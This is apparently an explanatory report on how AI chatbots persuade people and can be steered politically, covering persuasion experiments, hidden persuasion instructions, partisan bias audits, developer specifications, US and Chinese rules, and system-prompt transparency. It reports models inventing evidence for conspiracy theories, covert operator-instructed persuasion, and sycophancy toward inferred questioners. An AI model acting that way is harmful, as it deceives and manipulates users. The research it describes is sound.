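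Ordinary post-training can also make a model more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. This difference is larger than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

About 36 to 42 percent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. In one experiment, the effect fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, while for participants who instead read a 200-word message by the same model, it fell from 6.1 points to 3.0. The conversation's advantage over the short text therefore shrank from 2.7 points to 0.2.

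### More claims, less accuracy

Prompting a model to use facts and evidence makes it more persuasive largely because it makes more claims. Across the eight prompts, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

The researchers had a model with web search check all 466,769 claims, and its scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not. But the changes that most increased persuasion usually reduced accuracy:

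- Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts cut its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent.
- That version's share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower than its predecessor's.
- Letting the reward model pick replies lowered the share in open models by 2.2 points.

The team also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Such a chatbot would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. It would make about seven inaccurate claims per conversation (30 percent of 22.5 claims), compared with about one in the average conversation (16 percent of 5.6).

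The researchers warn against concluding that lies persuade better. As David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, told Science News, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff worked on the study, suggests that a model making many claims may run out of reliable facts. For example, a model arguing that Belmark started the war might have six good facts in favour, and if its instructions call for twenty-five, it will have to stretch or invent the rest.

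Two results support this explanation. Conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. One large model was also no more persuasive when told to make up information than when asked for facts. The second result is weak evidence, though, because the instruction to make up information raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

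The trade-off isn't inevitable either. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points and left persuasion about the same.

### Voters in three countries

Opinions about candidates might be harder to change than opinions about policies, since voters often know a lot about the candidates and are loyal to a party. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They randomly assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. The conversations changed people's preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. According to a summary of the paper, the conversations lasted three to five rounds, and roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month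 later.

As in the British experiments, facts and evidence about policy persuaded people more than talk about a candidate's character. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful, but Nature Asia reports that in all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-wing candidate.

Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published with the study, attribute this to imbalances in what the models "know". A model trained on more good arguments for one side will run out of good arguments sooner when it argues for the other. An operator could then give two candidates' chatbots identical, honest instructions and still unintentionally mislead one candidate's audience more than the other's. However, the finding depends on who judges accuracy, and people who think chatbots lean left may suspect that the fact-checking does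 too.

### The same model for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot can persuade people of something false as easily as it can correct them. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false.

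In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the ordinary version, it promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, and belief changed by about the same amount, rising by 11.9 points and falling by 12.9.

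One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour rose from 49 to 99 percent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. Most people moved much less. In the first experiment, only 7 percent of participants moved at least 40 points towards belief, while 16 percent moved that far away from it.

Participants didn't seem to notice that they were getting worse information. They rated the model that promoted the theory as no more biased than the one that debunked it, and thought its arguments were stronger. Trust in AI also rose more among participants who used the model that promoted the theory.

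The effect was easy to reverse. When the researchers told participants that the model had misled them and a second conversation corrected its claims, belief fell below where it had started. The participant who feared chemical spraying ended at 10 percent. Outside a laboratory, such a correction would require the company that misled people to admit it, or someone else to find out and reach the same users.

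Telling GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate arguments also helped. It then raised belief in conspiracy theories by just 4.6 points, while its debunking worked about as well as before. The newer GPT-5.2 refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. These results suggest that developers can reduce the risk, but an owner who wanted to deceive users could leave out the instruction and train the model not to refuse.

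This seems to conflict with the British finding that made-up information didn't help, but the difference is probably due to the topics. A model can find plenty of true facts for either side of a debate about taxes, but very few to support the claim that a secret plot is spraying the population. If so, making up information would matter most when the claim is false, which is the case that matters for disinformation.

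### What the experiments leave out

Even if all of these results are correct, chatbots may not change many minds in everyday use. The participants were paid volunteers who discussed the study's subject, usually with no one arguing the other side. In everyday use, people can change the subject, read something else or switch to another chatbot. However, Nature Asia reports that the voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. This might have made them more resistant than ordinary users and so reduced the measured effect.

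How persuasive AI looks also depends on what it is compared with. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI beat skilled, well-paid human persuaders, including elite debaters, across 18,978 conversations. But campaigns can use videos instead of text conversations, as they have for decades. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), 5,198 people either talked to a chatbot about immigration or watched a video of a human advocate, with no detectable difference in persuasion between the two, immediately or five weeks later.

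Competing sources should also weaken a chatbot's influence, though perhaps not by much. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct people's misconceptions about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party made the correction 28 percent less effective, so most of the effect remained. Because the correction was honest, the result also suggests that publicising the danger of steering can make accurate answers less persuasive.

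### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best test of the sceptics' argument. The researchers built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of the voters into three groups for another eight weeks, ending in late September 2026.

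One group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbot was supposed to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when it fitted naturally. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

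Velez and colleagues measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, those effects would have shifted the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The estimate for hidden persuasion is so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

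The hidden persuasion was weak partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the users it was meant to persuade had never seen the subject mentioned, so the team added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40 percent of those users never saw basic income mentioned.

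The estimated effect was also small among users who saw the chatbot's arguments because of the instruction, at 0.068 standard deviations. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards. If it faded as GPT-4o's effect did in the British study, about 0.14 standard deviations would remain after a month, still four times the effect of the hidden persuasion. Velez and colleagues could have checked this with a survey they had planned for four weeks later, but they cancelled it because the initial effect was so small.

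Users whose chatbot had the hidden instruction were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This supports the sceptics' point that people can choose another chatbot. But these users used and trusted the service about as much as everyone else did. They were also being paid to use it, so we can't tell from the study how many would have stopped using it without payment.

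### When the user raises the subject

A steered chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up a subject if the user asks about it. Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test of this during the first four weeks. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had instructions either to present social media favourably or to weigh its advantages and disadvantages. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as far as the hidden campaign for or against basic income. Three weeks later, the effect was 0.10 standard deviations.

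This is closer to the main worry about hidden instructions, which is that someone asks a question and gets a slanted answer. The effect was moderate and lasted fairly well. But the researchers told people what to discuss, so we can't infer from the study how often such conversations happen.

Conversations about elections seem to be a small share of chatbot use. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75 percent. On the researchers' own service, 0.74 percent of conversations concerned the midterms.

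These small shares add up over many conversations. Someone who has ten a week would have 80 in eight weeks. With 0.51 percent of conversations about elections, the chance that at least one of the 80 is about elections is 1 − 0.9949⁸⁰, or about 34 percent. With 5.75 percent about politics in the broad sense, between four and five of the 80 would be about politics on average.

That calculation assumes everyone is equally likely to ask. People who follow politics closely probably account for most of these conversations, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade. Grok's users may also ask about politics far more often than Claude's, since many of them come across it in public arguments on X. None of these figures include the AI summaries above search results.

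Convovo's findings about Grok and GPT need to be read alongside the one-in-10,000 figure, because a model that recommends one party's candidates almost every time will change few votes if hardly anyone asks it whom to vote for. Slanted answers about immigration or the economy would reach many more people.

### From opinions to elections

None of these experiments measured a change in an election result. As an illustration, suppose that 10 million people vote in Arland and 3 million of them use the same chatbot. If a hidden instruction led 1 percent of those users, or 30,000 people, to switch from one leading candidate to the other, the gap between the two would change by 60,000 votes, or 0.6 percent of the total.

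The owner would get about the same result if only 5 percent of the 3 million users had a long conversation that moved their votes by 21 points (3 million × 0.05 × 0.21 = 31,500). So rare conversations could matter as much as frequent hints if they were persuasive enough.

Both figures come from the basic-income experiment and are probably too high for an election. Velez and colleagues chose that subject because few Americans have firm opinions on it, and they expect smaller effects on divisive issues and in important elections. A rival candidate would also be campaigning. On the other hand, they tested one restrained instruction and didn't train the model to persuade or feed it biased sources. They say even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

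A steered chatbot might change people's factual beliefs as well as their opinions. Someone who asks who started the war between Arland and Belmark may have no opinion to defend and may just accept the answer. None of these studies tested the effect of one false sentence in a chatbot's reply to a sincere factual question. Costello and colleagues came closest, because their participants were unsure what to believe, but their chatbots argued at length.

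AISI says there is currently little evidence that anyone is using such systems to persuade people maliciously at scale. This is only limited reassurance, because ordinary polling could easily miss a one-point change in opinion and couldn't show that a chatbot had caused it. The clearest test would be to give randomly chosen users different answers and survey them later. Velez and colleagues had to build their own service to do this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could use its existing chatbot.

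## Whether a neutral setting exists, and who may choose it

If slanted answers can change opinions, the obvious remedy is to make chatbots neutral. Developers and governments both say they want this, but they disagree about what a neutral answer would contain, partly because "neutral" means different things for different kinds of question.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

When a question has an answer that can be checked against evidence, being neutral means applying the same standard of evidence whichever side benefits. Suppose a user asks whether Arland bombed Belmark's airfields on 2 March, and satellite photographs show fresh craters and burnt aircraft. The neutral answer is yes, though Arland's supporters may call it biased. A chatbot that gave the Arland government's denial the same weight as the photographs would be helping Arland.

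Evidence alone can't settle whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Two people can agree about how often courts convict the innocent and whether executions deter murder, and still disagree about what a murderer deserves. A chatbot that says "abolish it" has taken a side. Being neutral here usually means describing the main positions fairly without choosing one.

Someone still has to decide how much space each position gets. If 70 percent of a country's people supported the death penalty, a 200-word answer could give each side 100 words, or it could give supporters 140 and opponents 60. Either rule seems fair, and the second would make the answer vary by country.

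Many political questions mix fact and judgement. When a user asks who started the war, the dates of the bombing and the invasion are matters of fact, but whether massing troops on a border counts as starting a war is partly a judgement. A good answer would state the dates firmly and acknowledge where it relies on judgement.

### How Americans rate the answers

Andrew Hall of Stanford and two other political scientists put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the slant of the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The raters compared pairs of anonymised answers and made 180,126 evaluations, or 18 each, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

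On 18 of the 30 questions, the raters thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a milder left-leaning slant in the models of seven companies. The raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. They saw the second strongest in xAI's models, although xAI advertises them as unbiased.

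The agreement between the parties is the most convincing part of the study. Republicans might call any answer they dislike left-wing, but Democrats have no such reason to criticise answers that favour their own side.

A model from the Chinese company Alibaba recommended abolishing the death penalty, arguing that human life is always valuable. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers told models to be neutral, a Google model set out strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Raters found such answers less biased and higher in quality, and trusted them more.

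Ratings like these measure what people perceive, so they are a better guide to questions of value than to questions of fact. If most of Arland's citizens believed their government's denial, they would rate an accurate answer about the airfields as slanted. The neutral answers also used words such as "complex" and "careful consideration" more often. That language suits a question about the death penalty, but it would make a well-documented bombing sound doubtful. Hall accepts that perceptions can differ from facts, says that neutrality is "not a panacea", and warns that a neutral tone can reinforce the status quo.

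### Answers depend on who seems to be asking

Researchers more often measure political lean by giving models questionnaires written for people. Törnberg and Schimmel (*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, 2026) tested whether such questionnaires measure a fixed property of the model. In April 2026 they gave six models three well-known political tests and collected 30,990 responses. The largest test used 1,540 survey questions that American Democrats and Republicans had already answered, so the researchers could check whether each model answered more like Democrats or Republicans.

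All six models leaned left on all three tests when they had no information about who was asking. The researchers then took the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties and added one sentence, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In a separate check on 30 questions, they asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

| Who was asking | Questions on which the model was closer to Democrats | How often the model said the questioner wanted the Democratic answer |
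|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

When the researchers asked the models who the unnamed questioner probably was, 94 percent of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. The models often gave the multiple-choice format as the reason. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that part of the measured lean is sycophancy towards an imagined academic with left-wing views.

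This explanation fits the results well, but it has weaknesses. On the researchers' main measure, the models moved eight times as far for the Republican as for the Democrat. Much of that difference may arise because the models already agree with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions, so they have little room to move further left. A model might also treat "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to write like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably accounts for some of the effect.

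Törnberg and Schimmel also tried questioners with no stated politics. Answers to a student doing civics homework were almost the same as answers when no questioner was described, and answers to a retiree or an "ordinary American" moved only slightly to the right. So the leftward lean probably isn't just a reaction to academics. But they could not find a prompt they were willing to call neutral, because any wording may suggest something about its writer.

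The choice of questions also matters. The Political Compass Test, the most widely used of these questionnaires, has 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones, so a model that tended to agree with whatever it read would look right-wing. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) argue that a single left-right scale is not enough to describe a model's politics.

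*MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025) describes a team that put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily before the 2024 American election. The answers shifted, to varying degrees, when a user said "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". In the team's view, a developer who removed this dependence on the questioner would make chatbots more neutral about the election but less responsive to what users say about themselves. Sarah Cen, the lead author, suggests that chatbots start with a fairly generic answer and let the conversation add detail.

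### Does training for truth cause a lean?

Some people suspect that models lean left because the facts do. Fulay and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, mostly about everyday and scientific facts. They then had the models score pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same subject. The left-wing statements tended to score higher, and the gap was wider in larger models.

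Törnberg and Schimmel's later explanation doesn't obviously apply to this result, because a reward model scores a statement without answering anyone. Fulay and colleagues' finding also doesn't establish that the left is right more often. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Some climate claims are checkable, so training for truth could reasonably favour whichever side accepts the science. Whether unions deserve more power is largely a question of value, and knowing more facts about chemistry shouldn't affect the answer. The lean on unions more likely came from the pretraining text or from an accidental feature of the true statements, such as their style.

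A developer therefore can't assume that rewarding accuracy will produce political balance, or that a model with a measurable political lean is inaccurate.

### Voting advice in Japan

Most of this research concerns American politics, but Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, tested five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in the last week of Japan's February 2026 election campaign. They made 36,300 requests on behalf of invented voters, each with a gender, a home region and, in nearly all cases, one political opinion. The models could search the web and had to recommend one of eleven parties.

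When the models were not given a voter's opinion, they showed no general left-wing bias, and three of the five often recommended the governing Liberal Democrats. But when the voter opposed amending the constitution, the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party rose by 37 to 98 percentage points, even though two other parties, Reiwa Shinsengumi and the Social Democrats, held equally left-wing positions on that issue. Four more powerful models tested in March, including one from Anthropic, followed the same pattern.

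This advice can be slanted without being false. The Communist Party opposes the amendment, but so do its rivals, and a neutral adviser would name all of them or ask the voter another question.

Miyazaki and Hall trace the pattern to the pages models can access. The Communist Party publishes a newspaper, *Akahata*, on a website open to AI crawlers, while major Japanese newspapers have put up technical barriers to protect their copyright. The models often treated party pages as independent journalism. The pattern could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI, Google or xAI intending to help the party.

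The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Both versions of Grok cited national newspapers more than party sites, yet Grok showed the largest swings towards the Communist Party. Miyazaki and Hall say that the citations don't explain the differences between models. A useful test would be to hide the Communist Party's pages from the models and see whether the recommendations changed.

A company might have its chatbot decline to recommend anyone in order to stay neutral, but this creates a slant if the chatbot declines more often for users with certain political views. GPT-5 Mini declined in 20.2 percent of cases overall, 21.1 percent when the voter's opinion was right-wing and 16.4 percent when it was left-wing. For voters with right-wing views on foreign workers, it declined in 37.9 percent of cases.

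An American idea of balance may also fail abroad. Letting Grok search posts on X moved its recommendations slightly to the left, although many Americans would expect the opposite. Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* recommends that election commissions publish the parties' positions in machine-readable form. That would help with the facts, but as Hall points out in the same article, somebody would still have to decide how a chatbot should turn a voter's values into advice.

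### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, separated facts from values in much the same way as above. It told models to follow the evidence on whether the Earth is flat, and to describe different views on whether euthanasia should be legal without taking a stance. In its example about raising taxes on the wealthy, the model gives one paragraph to the benefits, one to the costs, and a third to the values that a decision has to balance.

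These rules leave much to judgement. Models should give each view attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support", but a popular view may have little evidence behind it, and the document doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. It also makes an exception for fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery, which models should plainly call wrong. Most people would agree about slavery, but both sides of the abortion debate say that a fundamental right is at stake, so someone at OpenAI has to decide whether the exception applies.

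The neutral stance is also only a default, which operators can override. In another of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in the policy, the model says no and argues against it. OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction, but generally allows such instructions, subject to its rules against some forms of deception. It is stricter about ChatGPT itself, where other companies' customisation must not introduce biases that stop users forming informed opinions.

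OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model can take a side when a user asks it to but should otherwise be objective. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

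OpenAI says it doesn't want models to decide for themselves which instructions are good for society, because if it trained them to do that, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a good reason for restraint, but OpenAI can't avoid such decisions altogether, since it has already decided that slavery is a settled question and euthanasia is not.

Models can also fall short of a published standard. When OpenAI tested compliance with the whole Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Constantin reports that, even after the 2026 revision, OpenAI said its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

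### How developers test for balance

In October 2025 OpenAI published a separate test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- inflaming the user's view
- stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own
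- covering only one side
- refusing without a good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for political bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of it. Most of ChatGPT's answers are not about politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. If 5.75 percent of answers were about politics, the share that Anthropic found in conversations with Claude, the rate among them would be up to about 0.17 percent. That is still low, but the test left out web search, which Miyazaki and Hall think was the source of the slant in Japan.

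*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, November 2025) reports a test using 1,350 pairs of prompts that asked for the same thing from opposite sides, such as essays in favour of each party's health policy. A Claude model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 96, two Claude models 95 and 94, GPT-5 89 and Meta's Llama 4 66.

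Google did best both here and with the American raters, but xAI rose from second worst with the raters to second best here. One reason may be that xAI had released a new model in between. The methods also differ, since the raters judged which way an answer leaned when nobody had asked for a side, while Anthropic checked whether a model would help both sides equally. A model can write excellent essays for either party on request and still lean left by default.

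Paired prompts also work badly for questions of fact. If one user asks for an essay arguing that Arland bombed the airfields and another asks for an essay arguing that it didn't, a model that helps both users equally well will score highly, even though one essay is false. So whoever writes the pairs must decide which disagreements deserve equal treatment.

Both companies used models as judges, which may introduce another bias. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models recognised far-left articles 19.2 percent of the time and far-right ones only 2.0 percent. A developer that relied on such a judge could push a balanced model to the right while believing it was removing a slant.

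### Leaving the choice to users

Hall has suggested that companies could offer several models with different political outlooks. No single company would then dictate values to everyone, and users would know what they had chosen. But he worries that people would hear only what they already believe.

The proposal suits questions of value better than questions of fact. A conservative and a progressive model could reasonably give different answers about the death penalty. If they gave conflicting answers about whether Arland bombed an airfield, at least one would be misinforming its users, even if those users had chosen it.

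Free Systems argues that without better ways to measure bias, technology executives effectively decide which way the models lean. That could lead to healthy competition between differing political views, or to media that a few billionaires control. Some governments have decided not to leave that choice to the executives.

### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy and sets two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

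In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Russell Vought (2025), who directs the White House budget office, which oversees federal purchasing, told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts for language models have to include both principles, and agencies should add them to existing contracts where practicable. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Vendors must hand over certain documents about their models. The guidance exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where they can.

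Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report biased answers. The Department of Energy (2026) told its staff by letter in May that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office changes the date.

There is a reasonable case for the order. A government has to choose which tools its employees use, and taxpayers of all parties pay for them. Officials who use a model to summarise evidence need it to be accurate. The guidance doesn't regulate what companies offer the public, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. The two principles roughly match the difference between facts and values. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

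Critics can point out that the order illustrates ideological dogmas with the phrase "such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion policies, and gives no example from the right. Vought's guidance omits the phrase when it states the principle, but the order still contains it.

Free Systems objected that the administration had not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. Vought's guidance partly addresses this by letting agencies ask for the results of vendors' own bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. But it sets no standard test or pass mark, so each agency has to judge the results for itself.

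Suppose an official complains that a chatbot said illegal immigrants did not vote in large numbers in 2020. The answer is accurate, and the truth-seeking principle should protect it. But the people who would rule on the complaint work for a president who says that election was stolen from him. A company with a large federal contract might soften the answer in advance to avoid the dispute. If it sells the same model to everyone, the public would get the softer answer too.

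### China's "core socialist values"

China's rules go much further. Since August 2023, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* have applied to AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, democracy and the rule of law. Providers must not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overturn the socialist system. The measures also ban discrimination and false information, and require companies to make answers more accurate.

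Officials have made these rules measurable, unlike the American ones. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, asks companies to prepare two sets of at least 500 test questions. A model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set, which covers forbidden content, and no more than 5 percent of those in the other, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't comply just by making its chatbot avoid the subject of China.

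Defenders of the Chinese approach can argue that every society has values it wants to protect, and that private companies, many of them foreign, have no better claim to choose those values than a government does. The rules are public and apply to every provider. Users in China at least know that the state restricts what chatbots may tell them, while Grok's users did not know about some of xAI's instructions.

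The rules wrongly treat questions of fact as questions of value. What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989 is a matter of fact, and an accurate answer would embarrass the Communist Party. A company that must be both accurate and loyal will normally choose loyalty, because the regulator can shut down its service. OpenAI's 2025 Spec uses the same subject as an example and classes both a refusal and an evasive answer about the square's cultural importance as violations.

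A developer has to steer its model to comply with either government's standard. Steering isn't wrong in itself, and it matters more who can challenge the official version of a fact. If Arland's parliament required chatbots' answers about the war to be true, and independent courts decided disputes using the satellite photographs, the law might do some good. If the defence ministry decided them, every chatbot in the country would have to repeat the ministry's claim that the airfields were never bombed.

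## Whether outsiders can detect steering

Companies and governments both have reasons to steer chatbots, so it matters whether outsiders can tell when they do. Outsiders can study what a company publishes and what its chatbot says. With enough work, they can often show that the answers lean one way or have changed, but they can rarely show which choice caused this or who made it.

### What a published system prompt shows

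The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine leading developers. As of June 2026, only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts behind their chatbots. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and three Chinese companies did not.

When a company publishes its prompts, anyone can check them for instructions that serve its interests. For example, Willison (2026) quotes part of a Claude prompt about American export controls, which had led to the suspension of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic told Claude to confirm the suspension and describe the controls fairly without offering personal opinions, where a company could easily have written something more self-serving.

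xAI has only partly kept its promise of May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts. When it corrected Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions that July, it posted the new lines on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But the same month it blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that this line is missing from the history of prompts xAI had published. xAI was updating that history by hand, and Willison recommends automatic publication instead.

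In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last change to the prompts, although the company had updated other projects there in September. xAI has released new versions of Grok since then, so it probably no longer uses the published prompts. DiResta had warned that publication might be "transparency theater" that would end if it embarrassed Musk. The out-of-date files fit that prediction, but neglect could also explain them.

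The published files include text that xAI adds to requests sent through its API. The 1,240 unseen tokens that Convovo found in requests to Grok 4.7 may be a later version of that text, but nobody can check without an up-to-date copy.

Anthropic's record is more regular but still incomplete. Its archive of dated prompts goes back to 2024, and Willison has turned it into files that let readers compare one version with the next. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic says it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Outsiders can't read the versions it uses when web search is on, including any instructions about which sources to trust.

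Even a complete archive of published prompts wouldn't prove which prompt a chatbot actually used. A company could publish one prompt and use another, either for everyone or for a small share of users. Asking the chatbot isn't reliable either. When a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its prompt, it refused and agreed that it had instructions not to reveal the text. Willison later thought that a display fault might explain the refusal, and concluded that outsiders couldn't tell whether it did. Reliable proof would require access to the company's servers. For example, an independent auditor could compare the published prompt with a random sample of real requests.

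A published prompt can also be accurate but omit the control that steers the model's answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said it hadn't changed the prompt. The Decoder suspects that xAI adjusted the model or its output another way, but different search results might also explain the change. When someone called for xAI to disclose such controls too, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

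### What outsiders can learn about training

If a developer publishes its training data, as the makers of Olmo 3 did, anyone can count how many documents blame Belmark for the war and see which websites they came from. In principle, researchers can also remove those documents, train the model again and compare the answers. This is the best test of the documents' effect, but it is expensive. Pretraining Olmo 3 took up to 1,024 chips for about 47 days, or at most 1.16 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating it would cost up to about $2.3 million. Researchers therefore usually train small models or train existing ones on additional text, as Waight and colleagues did with Llama 2.

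When training data is closed, outsiders have to rely on memorisation tests like those run by DFRLab and by Waight and colleagues. A negative result is only weak evidence that a text was missing from the training data, because a model can learn from a text without memorising it. Even a positive result doesn't show whether the developer included the text on purpose.

Some companies don't even compile their own general disclosures. For the December 2025 edition of its transparency index, Stanford CRFM, a research centre that studies large AI models, received reports from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. It had to prepare the reports on six others itself, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek.

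Developers publish almost nothing about their reward signals. We know that OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT‑4o's rewards only because OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. The nearest substitute for that information is a published standard of behaviour. According to the Future of Life Institute, only OpenAI and Anthropic had a detailed one as of June 2026, though Meta had promised to publish its own.

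Outsiders can use a company's published standard to judge how its models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the April 2025 update came out, so users could criticise the update by OpenAI's own rules. But they couldn't have learned from the Spec that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was partly to blame. A breach may result from a training mistake, an operator's instruction or a deliberate exception, and a slant that the standard permits would not count as a breach.

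### Comparing answers

Outsiders can also ask a chatbot the same questions in two languages, on two dates, or through the app and the API, and compare the answers. But more than one condition usually changes between the two tests. If a chatbot describes Arland's government more favorably in Arland's language, the cause could be a hidden instruction or the Arland newspapers in its training data.

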